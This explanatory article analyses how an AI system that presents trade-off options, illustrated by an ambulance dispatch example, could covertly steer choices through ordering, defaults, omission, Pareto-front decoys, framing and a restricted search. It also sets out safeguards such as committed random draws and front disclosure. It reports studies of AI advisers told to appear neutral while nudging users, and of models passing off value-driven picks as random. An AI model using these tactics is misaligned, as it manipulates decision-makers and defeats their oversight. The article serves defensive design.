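# Safeguards against steering when an AI system presents Pareto-optimal options

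## Pareto fronts, ways of steering a choice, and five safeguards

Decisions in public services, medicine and engineering usually have to serve several goals, which conflict past some point. For example, reservoir managers who store more water for irrigation also raise the risk of a flood. Multi-objective optimisation is a family of computing methods that search for good options while keeping the goals separate. They typically produce a list of defensible trade-offs, and a decision-maker (a person, a committee, a city council) picks one.

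An AI system that searches for options can also influence the choice among them, because it often decides which trade-offs to show, in what order, and with what default, chart and wording. If the system favours one option, the target, it can steer the choice by presenting the options in a way that makes the target more likely to be chosen. Here, a system favours an option if its training or instructions reward that outcome. Five safeguards against steering are random ordering, disclosure of the whole set of undominated options, selection rules fixed in advance, presentation by a separate system, and audits that compare choices across presentations.

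### Pareto optimality and the dispatch example

One option dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. An option is Pareto-optimal if no available option dominates it. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) defines dominance between AI policies formally: π dominates π′ when J_m(π) ≥ J_m(π′) for every objective m, and J_k(π) > J_k(π′) for at least one objective k, where J_m is the policy's score on objective m. The Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto set, and their scores form the Pareto front.

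Suppose an ambulance service needs a new dispatch policy (a rule for where vehicles wait and which call gets the next free vehicle). An optimizing system scores candidate policies on lives saved per year, the longest average wait in any district, and cost. It finds four worth showing.

| Policy | Lives saved a year | Longest average wait in any district | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 14 minutes | $10m |
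| B | 50 | 8 minutes | $10m |
| C | 56 | 11 minutes | $10m |
| D | 40 | 10 minutes | $6m |

None of these policies dominates another. A saves the most lives, B has the shortest wait and D is the cheapest, so no other policy can dominate them. C isn't the best on any measure, but only A saves at least as many lives as C's 56, and A's wait is three minutes longer. D's place on the front is the least secure because it depends entirely on D costing $4m less than B, which saves more lives and has a shorter wait.

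### Why designers return the trade-off to people

The alternative is to fix weights beforehand and let the system maximise one number. Suppose the score for each of the three $10m policies is lives saved minus w times the wait in minutes. A scores highest if w is below 1⅓, C if w is between 1⅓ and 2, and B if w is above 2. An engineer who sets w to 1.4 instead of 1.3 changes the choice from A to C, quite possibly without asking anybody at the ambulance service.

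That is one of five complaints that *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) makes about the usual workflow, in which engineers adjust a single reward until the behaviour looks acceptable. This workflow puts decision power "where it does not belong: with the engineers". The engineers also see only the policies that their few trial weightings produce, so they may miss a much better one. The resulting decisions are hard to explain. For example, a robot that broke a vase can report that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower, when its owner wanted to hear that swerving would have added half a percentage point to the chance of hitting the dog. The two remaining complaints are that people's preferences change, which forces retraining, and that some preferences cannot be expressed as a weighted sum.

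The last of these is partly a matter of geometry. If C saved 54 lives instead of 56, it would still be on the front, because nothing would dominate it. But no value of w would make it win, since it would need w above 2 to beat A and below 1⅓ to beat B. A committee might well want this policy, but a system with fixed weights would never return it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) cites this failure of weighted sums alongside a related one, that a large enough task reward can outweigh any rule written in as a finite penalty. For example, if a system is penalized for letting a district wait more than 12 minutes, it may still do so when the reward exceeds the penalty.

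The case for returning the choice to people is stronger when the objectives are ethical. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a separate reward for each goal so that trade-offs among safety, fairness and efficiency stay explicit, and Hayes and colleagues note that many people may find it unacceptable to add moral and economic factors into one sum. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that some choices are hard because neither option is better and yet they are not equal. If one option improved slightly, the chooser would still have no preference. Neither a single score nor a Pareto front can express this. A score ranks every pair or calls it a tie, and two options can both be on the front whether a person finds them equal, incomparable or very different in value. People can recognise a hard choice and deliberate until they have a preference. But Wang doubts that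 keeping a human in the loop is enough in many settings, and a self-driving car, which picks a trajectory at every time step, has no time to consult anyone. The case for returning the choice is strongest for slow, important decisions like the dispatch policy.

There is also a psychological reason to ask people for their preferences after the search. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes asking before, during and after the search, and points to research suggesting that people often work out their preferences only when they choose. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) describes a practical benefit of asking afterwards. The front does not depend on anyone's preferences, so a decision-maker who changes their mind can pick another policy from it without new training. But if preferences form while people look at the options, whoever arranges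 the options helps shape those preferences and can therefore steer the choice.

In a small trial in Amsterdam, the form of the questions may have affected which option people chose. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, simulated 256 traffic-light settings for a busy part of the city, scored them on 11 objectives and kept the 75 that were not dominated. Two municipal experts then searched those 75 by answering a tool's questions. They arrived at the same setting when they ranked options, but at different settings when they compared options two at a time. The trial is very weak evidence because it had only two participants, and nobody was trying to steer them.

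The allocation of donor lungs in the United States is a more serious case. The national policy ranks patients by a score with six weighted parts, and Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues helped a committee choose the weights (*Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*). They simulated 10,000 random sets of weights, 20 times each, trained models to predict the results, and plotted deaths on the waiting list against the distance that lungs travel. They marked a "critical point" on the curve, at about 10% weight on placement efficiency (the part of the score that favours nearby patients), beyond which longer journeys saved few extra lives. The committee adopted 10%, and the policy has been in force since 9 March 2023. A separate registry confirmed the diminishing returns in its own simulations, so the advice looks good and the committee's decision sensible. But an outside observer would see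 much the same thing if marking the point had also helped persuade the committee.

### Six ways to steer

An AI system can steer a user with the same tools it uses to help. *Self++* (2026), a proposal for AI assistance in extended reality, describes the AI as a "choice architect" that makes options which fit the user's goals easier to notice and compare, on condition that it does not covertly redirect those goals. Suppose that the dispatch system is not bound by this condition and that its target is A.

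Steering can begin with the order of the options. If A is listed first, the committee sees 60 lives first and then reads B as a loss of ten, whereas if B is listed first, it sees eight minutes first and reads A as six minutes too slow. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) reports that people in a wide range of fields tend to give more weight to evidence near the start of a sequence.

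Setting a default is a blunter way to steer. The approval form arrives with A already ticked, or under the covering memo A takes effect next month unless the committee objects. The standard example comes from American pensions, where automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) recounts. The effect on a dispatch decision could be much smaller, because a committee has to vote, while an employee may never get round to filling in a form.

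A system can steer people by leaving options out. If it omits C, some members who would have settled for 56 lives and 11 minutes will choose A instead. The omission is easy to justify, because Osika and colleagues note that a problem with five objectives can produce hundreds of solutions, so somebody has to shorten the list. Which omissions help depends on the option the system is steering towards. People tend to favour an option more when it lies between two extremes (the compromise effect), so a system steering towards C would keep A on the list. Without A, C becomes the extreme, with the most lives saved and the longest wait.

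The system can also add an option that it expects almost nobody to choose, called a decoy. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which people choose between gambles. An 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15 are hard to choose between. Adding a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble in both probability and payoff, makes people more likely to choose the first. Adding a 62% chance of $13 instead has the same effect for the second. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* reports that decoys also affect wine purchases in shops.

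A Pareto front can contain a decoy, even though the decoys in these examples are dominated and a front contains only undominated options. The dispatch system can add policy A2, which saves 58 lives, has a longest wait of 15 minutes and costs $9.9m. A beats A2 on lives and waiting time, the two objectives the committee cares about most, but does not dominate it because A2 is $100,000 cheaper. None of the other policies dominates A2 either, since B and C save fewer lives and cost more, and D saves fewer lives. A2 is therefore on the front, and filtering out dominated options will not remove it.

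A near-miss like this can still work as a decoy. Howes and colleagues cite a follow-up to the original decoy studies in which the added option was inferior to the target but not strictly dominated, and choices still shifted toward the target. Being on the Pareto front is also a weak requirement. In Wang's example, neither preventing the Holocaust nor having a piece of cake dominates the other if cake counts as an objective.

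Howes and colleagues argue that responding to decoys can be rational. Someone who can judge overall value only roughly, but can see clearly that A beats A2 on two counts, has learned something about A and will choose better on average by using it. This defence is fair when the options arise on their own, but much less reassuring when whoever added A2 picked it for its effect on the choice.

Wording can also steer a choice. Doctors who describe a treatment by its survival rate get consent far more often than doctors who describe it by its mortality rate, according to the research that *Mecha-nudges for Machines* reviews. The dispatch system could write that A "saves 60 lives a year" and that B "gives up ten lives a year for a shorter wait", or it could write that A "leaves one district waiting 14 minutes". All three statements are true. A chart can have a similar effect, since starting the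 axis for lives at 40 makes the gap between A and C look larger. A system that talks with the user has even more ways to steer. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), the experimenters told an AI adviser to discuss all the options in a balanced way and appear neutral while nudging the user. They promised it 100 points if the user ended up preferring a hidden target, 50 for either of two other options, and none for the option that suited the user best.

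The last method acts on the search for options, before anything is displayed. An option is Pareto-optimal if no *available* option dominates it, and the search determines which options are available. Suppose that a policy with 57 lives, 9 minutes and $10m is possible. It would remove C from the front and be a serious rival to A. A system that searches elsewhere never finds this policy, yet it can truthfully say that it is showing the committee every undominated policy it has. This can happen unintentionally. Papalexopoulos and colleagues point out that when committees simulate only a handful of organ policies, those policies may not reflect the full range of trade-offs. Generating more options also affects choices. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) introduced people facing a personal decision to AI-generated avatars of their future selves, and consideration of alternatives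 beyond those the participants had first named rose more than sevenfold. The AI had introduced these alternatives, though they may have been good ones.

### The steering range

The steering range measures how much room a system has to steer a choice, which helps in comparing safeguards. It is the difference between the highest and lowest probability that the decision-maker picks the target, over all the presentations the system is free to use. If p(s) is the probability that the committee picks A under presentation s, the range is the maximum of p(s) minus the minimum. Suppose, with invented figures, that the dispatch system can choose among four presentations.

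| Presentation | Probability that the committee picks A |
|---|---|
| A listed last, no default | 0.20 |
| A listed first, no default | 0.28 |
| A listed first, A2 added | 0.35 |
| A listed first, A2 added, A ticked in advance | 0.55 |

The range is 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35. A ban on defaults removes the last row and cuts the range to 0.15. If the service also bans A2, it falls to 0.08, which is the effect of order alone.

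The measure depends on the committee as well as the system. Members who agreed beforehand that no district may wait more than 12 minutes will reject A however the page looks, so the range will be close to zero. A range of zero also doesn't mean that the display is neutral. If the service's regulations required the presentation in the last row, the system couldn't choose another one and the range would be zero, but A would still win 55% of the time.

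### Five safeguards

Random ordering guards only against steering through the order of options. A new random draw, rather than the optimizing system, sets the order for each decision-maker or each sitting, so A is as likely to come last as first.

The second safeguard, disclosure of the front, addresses omission. The decision-maker receives every undominated option that the search found. If there are too many to read, the decision-maker instead receives a shorter list with a coverage guarantee, which is a proven limit on how much better any omitted option can be than the nearest one shown. This safeguard does not cover policies that the search never found, unless the guarantee extends to every feasible policy.

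With a prior selection rule, the ambulance service decides which options will qualify, or which one will win, before it sees any results. It might drop any policy that another beats on both lives and waiting time, unless the beaten policy is at least $1m cheaper. This rule removes A2 and keeps D. Or it might take the policy that saves the most lives with no district waiting over 12 minutes, which selects C. The first kind of rule is meant to counter omission and decoys, while the second is meant to counter the effect of the display as a whole, because it leaves no final choice for the display to influence.

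A separate presenter is a second system that took no part in the search and does not share the goal of the system that ran it. The presenter receives the policies and their scores, writes the descriptions, draws the charts and sets the default, if there is one. This safeguard mainly addresses steering through wording and defaults, and also through order if the presenter arranges the list.

A presentation audit tests for steering by experiment. The auditors show the same policies in different ways, for instance to comparable groups of people, and measure how much the choices differ. They can vary the order, defaults, wording or the presence of a decoy like A2. The result estimates the steering range over the presentations they tried.

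## Theory: what a random order removes

Random ordering is the simplest of the five safeguards, and we can work out its effect using economists' models of choice. Standard choice theory starts from a set of options, so order cannot matter. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, instead treat a person as a function that takes a list and returns one item on it. The same four dispatch policies in a different order make a different list, so the person may choose differently.

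### People who respond to order

Someone who reads everything and has a strict ranking of the policies will choose the same one in any order. A satisficer takes the first option that meets a threshold, or the last on the list if none does, so the order can change the choice. Other people keep a favourite as they read down the list and drop it only for something better by a clear margin, which helps the early items. *The Complexity of Shelflisting* (2016) studies such people from the seller's side, as buyers in front of a shelf, some of whom start from the far end.

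Suppose a committee member takes the first policy listed that saves at least 55 lives. A (60 lives) and C (56) qualify, while B and D do not, so the member picks whichever of A and C comes first. A dispatch system that sets the order therefore decides which of the two the member picks, and its steering range is 1.

Rubinstein and Salant prove that one condition identifies the mildest order effects. The condition is that splitting a list in two, choosing from each part, and then choosing between the two winners always gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. A person who meets it behaves like someone who has a ranking with ties and uses the order only to break them. Order can still steer such a person between options they don't like equally, because satisficers also meet the condition, and their "ties" are options that are merely good enough. As Salant and Rubinstein (2008) point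 out in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, a satisficer may well prefer one acceptable option to another but stop reading before reaching it.

The 2008 paper extends the model from order to frames. A frame (the f of the title, where A is the set of options) is any observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. Examples include defaults and the number of options a person has time to consider. An order that carries real information about quality is not a frame.

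### Why the steering range falls to zero

Four policies can appear in 24 orders. Let p(o) be the probability that the committee picks A when it sees order o. A system that sets the order can pick whichever o suits its goal. If a lottery sets the order instead, with probability μ(o) for each, A's chance becomes the sum of μ(o) × p(o) over all 24 orders. That sum doesn't depend on which policy the system favours, so the range between A's highest and lowest chance is zero. Rubinstein and Salant use the same sum to explain why a person with a fixed rule can look erratic to an observer who cannot see the order.

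The argument holds for any odds that the system cannot influence. A lottery that put A first 90% of the time would also reduce the range to zero. Equal odds matter for fairness between the policies. The argument also does not depend on knowing which positions attract people. This is useful because the favoured position varies in the evidence that Rubinstein and Salant review. Judges at the Eurovision Song Contest favoured late performers, while shoppers tended to take products from the middle of a shelf.

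The system must also fix the options and their descriptions before the draw. Suppose there are two policies, A and B, and two ways of describing A. With the first description, A is chosen 60% of the time when it is listed first and 40% when it is listed second. The second description reverses these rates. If the system commits to either description before a fair draw, A's chance of being chosen is 50%. If it can write the description after seeing the order, it can raise that chance to 60% or lower it to 40%, so it again has a range of 20 points.

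### What chance still decides

If a committee choosing only between A and B picks A 55% of the time when A comes first and 45% when it comes second, a system that sets the order can change A's chance by 10 percentage points. Setting the order by a fair coin removes this influence and makes A's chance 50%, whichever policy the system favours.

The order still decides some of the choices. Among many such committees, some would pick A in either order, some B in either order, some whichever option came first, and some whichever came second. A gets 55% of the choices when it comes first, from the first-pickers and the committees that always pick A, and 45% when it comes second, from the second-pickers and those same committees. First-pickers therefore outnumber second-pickers by 10 percentage points, so the coin decides at least one choice in ten. The share could be much larger, because if 15%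 are first-pickers and 5% are second-pickers, the totals are still 55% and 45%, but the coin decides one choice in five. Finding the actual share would require data on how the same committees respond to both orders.

In a large election with a separate draw for each voter, this luck averages out. A's expected share is 45% plus 10 points times the fraction of voters who saw A first. With 10,000 voters, that fraction is usually within a percentage point of one half, so the draws shift A's share by at most about a tenth of a point. The ambulance committee draws only once, and its chance of picking A is then either 55% or 45%. An election that draws one order and prints it on every ballot has the same problem, however many people vote.

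Even for one-off decisions, flipping a coin to order the options is better than letting the system order them. If a thousand ambulance services use the same system, it can push all of them towards A, whereas a thousand separate coin flips would push about half of them each way.

### Committing to the draw

A random draw is little use if the system can discard results that don't suit its goal. With four policies, a fair draw puts A first 25% of the time. If the system can draw five times and keep the result it prefers, it can put A first unless A misses first place in all five draws, so the probability rises to 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. (With five redraws after the original draw, it is 82%.) Suppose the committee picks A 28% of the time when it comes first and 20% of the time otherwise. The system can then set A's chance of being picked anywhere between about 20% and 26%, which recovers six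 of the eight percentage points that random ordering was meant to remove. Each draw is still random, so a test of the random number generator would not reveal the problem.

The optimizing system should not make the draw itself. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) asked language models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends, and compared the picks with the models' own ratings of 100 activities. GPT-5.5's picks correlated with its ratings at 0.82. Access to a precise clock reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often checked the time before deciding which reading would mean which activity. With a coin-flip tool, where heads naturally stands for the first option, the correlation fell to 0.14. The models mostly presented their picks as random. They may have been partly choosing what they rated as best for the friends, but the friends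 had asked for a random pick.

Models are much better at random selection when they are given a random number from outside. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), four models had to select requests for review at random. When each request came with a random number, the models followed it in 383 of 384 answers. In another test, without random numbers, a model called Sol selected 41 of 48 requests whose ID numbers were in the lowest 1% of the range, and none of 48 ordinary ones. Anyone able to choose an ID could have influenced that selection.

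When neither side trusts the other to draw, both can contribute to the result. The idea goes back to Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, where a divorced couple toss a coin over the phone to decide who gets the car. Mell, Kelsey and Shook (2019), in *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness*, describe a simple version called commit-then-reveal. Between the ambulance service and the company that runs the dispatch system, it could work like this:

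1. The system submits the policies and their descriptions, which nobody can change afterwards. The two sides agree on a table of the 24 possible orders, numbered 0 to 23.
2. Each side privately generates a long random number and publishes its hash, a kind of fingerprint that is easy to compute from the number but practically impossible to reverse. (With only 24 possible numbers, the other side could hash them all and see which one matched.)
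3. Once both hashes are public, each side reveals its number and checks the other's number against its hash.
4. They combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. They divide the result by 24, and the remainder gives the order.

The order is random if at least one side chose its number at random, so neither side has to trust the other. Without the hashes, whoever revealed second could choose a number that produced the order they wanted.

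The weakness is that whoever reveals second learns the result first and can quit if it is unwelcome, claiming that a computer failure destroyed the number. Mell and colleagues call this hitting the reset button. If a new draw follows, the company gets two tries, and A's chance of first place rises from 25% to 44%. Blum's remedy was a judge who could make both parties finish. Mell and colleagues describe others, such as a deposit that a party loses if it refuses to reveal, or a puzzle that lets everyone else recover the number after an hour or so. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) uses a first round of commitments to randomize who reveals last in the second round.

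Two parties cannot completely prevent bias in a coin toss if the honest one must get a result even when the other quits. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, by Moran, Naor and Segev, cites Richard Cleve's 1986 theorem that one side can always bias a toss of r rounds by an amount of order 1/r. Adding rounds therefore reduces the bias without eliminating it. A completely fair toss is possible with more than two parties if a majority are honest.

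Most committees can randomize the order without cryptography. A clerk who doesn't favour any policy can shuffle four slips of paper after the system has submitted its list. Cryptography is worth the trouble when the clerk might have a favourite or when outsiders need proof that the shuffle was fair. For example, *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes a way for an internet standards body to pick committee members from volunteers so that anyone can check the draw.

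### What random order leaves or makes worse

Flattering descriptions and decoys like A2 can still work in any position. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) simulated attacks on a design with committed randomness. Attacks on the order never succeeded, but 30% of attacks on the framing did.

Random order also gives each listed option an equal chance of coming first, so a system can gain by adding similar options. The member who takes the first policy that saves at least 55 lives will pick A half the time and C half the time. If the system adds A2, which saves 58 lives with a 15-minute wait, the member picks A or A2 two-thirds of the time. This helps a system that favours long-wait, high-lives policies in general, but not one that favours A alone, because A's own chance falls to a third.

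When someone reads only part of a long list, a random order leaves out options at random. If a traffic planner looks at only the first ten of the 75 settings in the Amsterdam trial, each setting has an 87% chance of going unseen, including the one the planner would have liked best. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine being journal editors with seven arbitrarily numbered papers and time to read three. Of these students, 79% would have read paper 1 and only 14% paper 5, so whoever numbers the papers could change a paper's chance of being read by up to 65 percentage points. Random numbering would give every paper the same 43% chance, so the best paper would go unread more often than not. The survey was hypothetical, and it measured which papers people would read, not which they would choose.

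A random order also removes sorting that helps the chooser. Salant and Rubinstein note that a planner who wanted to help a satisficer would put the better options first. Suppose another committee member accepts any policy that saves at least 50 lives, and among those prefers shorter waits. If the list is sorted by waiting time, this member picks B, with an 8-minute wait. If the order is random, the member is equally likely to pick A, B or C, and the average wait is 11 minutes. If a system that favours A puts it first, the wait is 14 minutes. People whose choices don't depend on position gain little from a random order. *Markov Stochastic Choice* (2024) argues that designers can use lists and recommendations to make choosing easier for them.

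### Rotation and sorting

Rotation is an alternative when many people choose. The list moves round by one place for each new group of readers, so every option comes first equally often. This removes the luck of separate draws, at least for position, but the system can still steer if it sets the starting list. Suppose all members pick the first policy that saves at least 55 lives, which only A and C do, and the starting list is A, C, B, D. A wins in three of the four rotations, because the lists that begin with B and D also reach A before C. If A and C swap places in the starting list, A wins in only one of the four.

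Printing half the lists forwards and half backwards has a different flaw. Rubinstein and Salant consider a person who likes three options equally and always picks the first one listed. The person picks each option half the time when it is listed with only one of the others, but never picks the middle one when all three are listed.

Sorting the options by an objective that the committee names also prevents the system from choosing their order. For members with the 55-life threshold, the methods compare as follows.

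| How the order is set | Lowest chance of A | Highest chance of A | Steering range |
|---|---|---|---|
| System chooses the order | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One committed random draw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rotation from the system's starting list | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Rotation from a random starting list | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sort by lives saved, at the committee's request | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sort by shortest wait, at the committee's request | 0 | 0 | 0 |

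Sorting makes A either certain or impossible for these members, so it is far from neutral, but the committee's own priority decides which. The committee has to name the objective without a hint from the system, because the system's range goes back to 1 if it can suggest "lives saved" or "waiting time".

For a long list, sorting is usually better than a random order, because people who read only the top will see the options that do best on something they care about. But they will also see the options that do worst on something else. When only two objectives vary, sorting a Pareto front by one of them puts it in reverse order on the other. From best to worst, the three $10m policies rank A, C, B by lives saved and B, C, A by waiting time, so a committee that sorts by lives saved and stops reading early sees the policies with the longest waits.

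## Theory: how far disclosing the front limits omission

Random ordering and sorting don't stop the dispatch system from omitting policies. If it has found A, B, C and D and only has to include A, it can choose among eight lists, because it can show or omit each of the other three. Requiring it to show every undominated policy it has found leaves only the list of all four. The committee's choice may still depend on order and wording, but the system can no longer make A more popular by leaving out C.

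### Fronts that are too large to show

Full disclosure is easy with four policies, but some fronts contain infinitely many options. A reservoir manager can release any fraction of the stored water, and each fraction may be a different undominated trade-off between irrigation and flood risk, so no list could include them all.

Finite fronts can also be very large. Suppose the ambulance service is considering 20 upgrades. The first costs $1,000 and saves one hour of waiting a year, and each of the others costs and saves twice as much as the one before. Every package of upgrades has a different cost, and a more expensive package always saves more time, so no package dominates another and the front contains all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) of them. In *Output-sensitive Complexity of Multiobjective Combinatorial Optimization*, Bökler, Ehrgott and colleagues (2016) collect examples of such exponential growth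 from standard problems like route planning, all with only two objectives.

These are worst cases, and fronts are usually smaller in practice. Bökler and colleagues cite a proof that if the numbers behind all but one of the objectives contain some randomness, the expected size of the front is at most proportional to n²ᵈ, where n is the number of yes-or-no decisions and d the number of objectives. That is much slower than exponential growth in n, but n²ᵈ is already 160,000 for 20 decisions and two objectives.

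People reach their limit much sooner. Osika and colleagues report that comparing trade-offs can be overwhelming with as few as three or four objectives. Sometimes there isn't time to compute the front. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in brachytherapy, where doctors place a radiation source inside the body, a dense set of treatment plans can take hours to produce while the patient is under anaesthesia.

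### Approximate Pareto sets

A shorter list can replace the front if it has a coverage guarantee. In *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000) study a guarantee that limits, in percentage terms, how much worse the listed options can be. A list is an ε-approximate Pareto set if, for every feasible option s′, it contains an option s that is at least as good as s′, to within a factor of 1 + ε, on every objective. When higher scores are better, this means (1 + ε) × fᵢ(s) ≥ fᵢ(s′) for every objective i. When lower is better, as with waits and costs, the listed figure can be at most 1 + ε times the omitted one.

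With a tolerance of 10%, C can stand in for A. It saves 56 lives, and 56 × 1.1 is 61.6, which is more than A's 60. C also has a shorter wait and the same cost. Nothing can stand in for the other three:

- B has an 8-minute wait, so a substitute could have at most 8.8 minutes.
- D costs $6m, so a substitute could cost at most $6.6m.
- C has an 11-minute wait, which rules out A, since its 14 minutes exceed the limit of 12.1. B and D save too few lives.

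The list B, C, D therefore meets the guarantee, and A is optional. A system that favours A can no longer omit C, but a system that favours C can still show A if the compromise effect helps C more, or hide A if the lack of a rival helps C more. A tolerance of 5% prevents this, because C then counts for only 58.8 lives and A has to appear.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis use a grid to prove that a fairly short list always exists. They divide the range of each objective into bands, each with a top 1 + ε times its bottom. The bands cut the space of possible scores into cells, and they list one undominated option from every cell that contains any. Two options in the same cell differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε on each objective, so either can stand in for the other.

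An objective that runs from m to M needs ln(M/m) / ln(1 + ε) bands, rounded up. With ε at 10%, lives from 40 to 60 need five bands, waits from 8 to 14 minutes need six, and costs from $6m to $10m need six, which makes 180 cells. Keeping only the policy that saves the most lives in each combination of wait band and cost band shortens the list to at most 36 policies, even if millions are feasible within those ranges. The grid does not always find the shortest list. Here it keeps both A and C because they fall in different cells.

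The number of cells grows polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/ε, but exponentially with the number of objectives. With ten objectives of six bands each, even the shorter method can list up to about ten million options. When returns diminish, a uniform grid wastes entries on the flat part of the curve. A method in *Approximate Pareto Frontiers for Submodular Utility and Cost Tradeoffs* (2026) looks for cost ranges in which extra cost adds little utility, and uses the lowest-cost option in each range to represent the rest.

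### Regret-minimizing sets

The other kind of guarantee limits how much a person loses overall by choosing from the short list. *Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases* (Nanongkai, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2010) assumes that each person scores options by a weighted sum, with weights that nobody else knows. The person's regret ratio is the fraction by which the best score on the short list falls below the best score in the whole set. The maximum regret ratio is the largest value this fraction can take for any non-negative weights.

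The method needs objectives where higher is better, so for the three $10m policies we can replace the wait with how many minutes it is below 20. A has 60 lives and 6 minutes, B has 50 and 12, and C has 56 and 9. If a minute is worth w lives, their scores are 60 + 6w, 50 + 12w and 56 + 9w. Suppose the display shows only A and B. The loss from leaving out C is largest when w is 1⅔, where A and B both score 70 and C scores 71, so the maximum regret ratio is 1/71, or 1.4%.

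| Shown | Omitted | Who loses most | Maximum regret ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | Someone who values a minute at 1⅔ lives | 1.4% |
| B and C | A | Someone who cares only about lives | 6.7% |
| A and C | B | Someone who cares only about waiting | 25% |

By this measure C is the policy to drop, although the 10% tolerance required C and made A optional. C is only one life better than the average of A and B (55 lives and an 11-minute wait), so a weighted sum gives it little credit. But the committee cannot choose an average. If C is dropped, a member who refuses any wait over 12 minutes has to take B, which saves six fewer lives a year than C. A weighted sum cannot represent this member's preferences. The list with the lowest regret also suits a system that favours A, because it leaves out the compromise.

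Omitting the 54-life version of C would cause no regret, because no weighted sum would pick it. Nanongkai and colleagues call such options junk points and prove that adding them to the pool never changes the regret ratio of a list, so a car dealer cannot manipulate the selection by adding cars that nobody wants. This helps against the decoy A2, which is junk because A or D beats it under any weights. But the measure does not distinguish the decoy from the 54-life compromise.

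The regret ratio is the same whether time is measured in minutes or seconds, but it depends on the baseline. If the service counts minutes below 60 instead of below 20, the regret from omitting B falls from 25% to 6%, slightly less than the regret from omitting A. The service should therefore set the baseline itself.

Nanongkai and colleagues prove that for d objectives some list of k options always has a maximum regret ratio of at most

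(d − 1) / (⌊(k − d + 1)^(1/(d−1))⌋ + d − 1),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The size of the full set doesn't matter. With two objectives the bound is 1/k, so ten options guarantee 10%. With three objectives the same guarantee takes 326 options. Real lists often do much better than the bound. In the researchers' tests with six objectives, 20 options kept the regret at or below 16%, where the formula would allow 83%. There is no general bound when the list has fewer options than there are objectives, so a two-option display of the full dispatch problem, with cost included, has no guarantee until someone calculates its regret.

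### How many options to show

Nanongkai and colleagues suggest showing about twice as many options as there are objectives, which kept regret below 20% in their tests. For the ambulance service, that would be six. Boehmer and Wittmann (2025), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, also find that extra options help a lot at first and much less later.

Which options are listed matters as much as how many. Boehmer and Wittmann compare three measures of a good list. Uniformity spreads the listed options as far apart as possible. Coverage keeps every omitted option close to a listed one. Directed coverage does the same but counts only the respects in which the omitted option is better than the listed one. On 19 test problems, lists built for uniformity or coverage were typically more than 50% worse on directed coverage than lists built for it. Uniformity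 and coverage are also flawed in that improving a listed option can remove it from the list. Because the measures can produce different lists, a system that can choose the measure after seeing the options has some control over which ones are omitted.

With three or more objectives, finding the best list under any of these measures is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is efficient in every case. A committee may therefore never know whether it has the best possible list. But a computer can easily check how well a given list covers a published front by comparing each omitted option with the listed ones. The service can publish the full front for others to check and give the committee six policies to read.

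In recent theory, the best number of options to show depends on how much people say about what they want. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models a shopper who describes their preferences imperfectly, receives a random sample of products that may suit them from an AI assistant, and picks one. Describing preferences and reading the list both take effort. When both efforts matter, the best number of products grows exponentially, but slowly, with the number of product features. With 15 features and plausible effort levels, it is 15. If the assistant can also adjust how closely its sample follows the description, the best policy for large numbers of features relies only on describing preferences or only on reading the list, whichever takes less effort.

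Dong and colleagues assume that the assistant and the shopper have the same goal. A dispatch system with a target could misuse their result, for example by treating a vague remark about saving lives as a full description of preferences and showing only A. This is a reason for the service to set the number of options. In Chen and colleagues' more interactive approach, people see a few options at a time and tighten or relax their limits. A second component then searches for good options they may have overlooked, so that they can trust their final choice. That should help if the software is neutral, but if it has a target, that target could affect which overlooked options it shows.

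### Who can check that a front is complete

A claim that a list is complete is much easier to refute than to prove. Suppose the dispatch system submits A, B, C and D as the full front, and a rival company finds the policy that the search missed in the earlier example (57 lives, 9 minutes, $10m). No listed policy is as good on all three objectives, so the list is incomplete, and anyone who trusts the simulator can confirm this by scoring one policy. The discovery also weakens the coverage guarantee, because the maximum regret from showing only A and B rises from 1.4% to 7.1%. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a regret bound for one set of options does not generally carry over to another.

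Failing to find an undisclosed better policy is weak evidence that none exists. If a dispatch policy consists of 40 yes-or-no decisions, there are about 1.1 trillion policies. An auditor who scores 10,000 of them at random has about one chance in 110 million of hitting a single hidden policy. A larger sample can show that undisclosed better policies are rare, but the omission matters even if there is only one.

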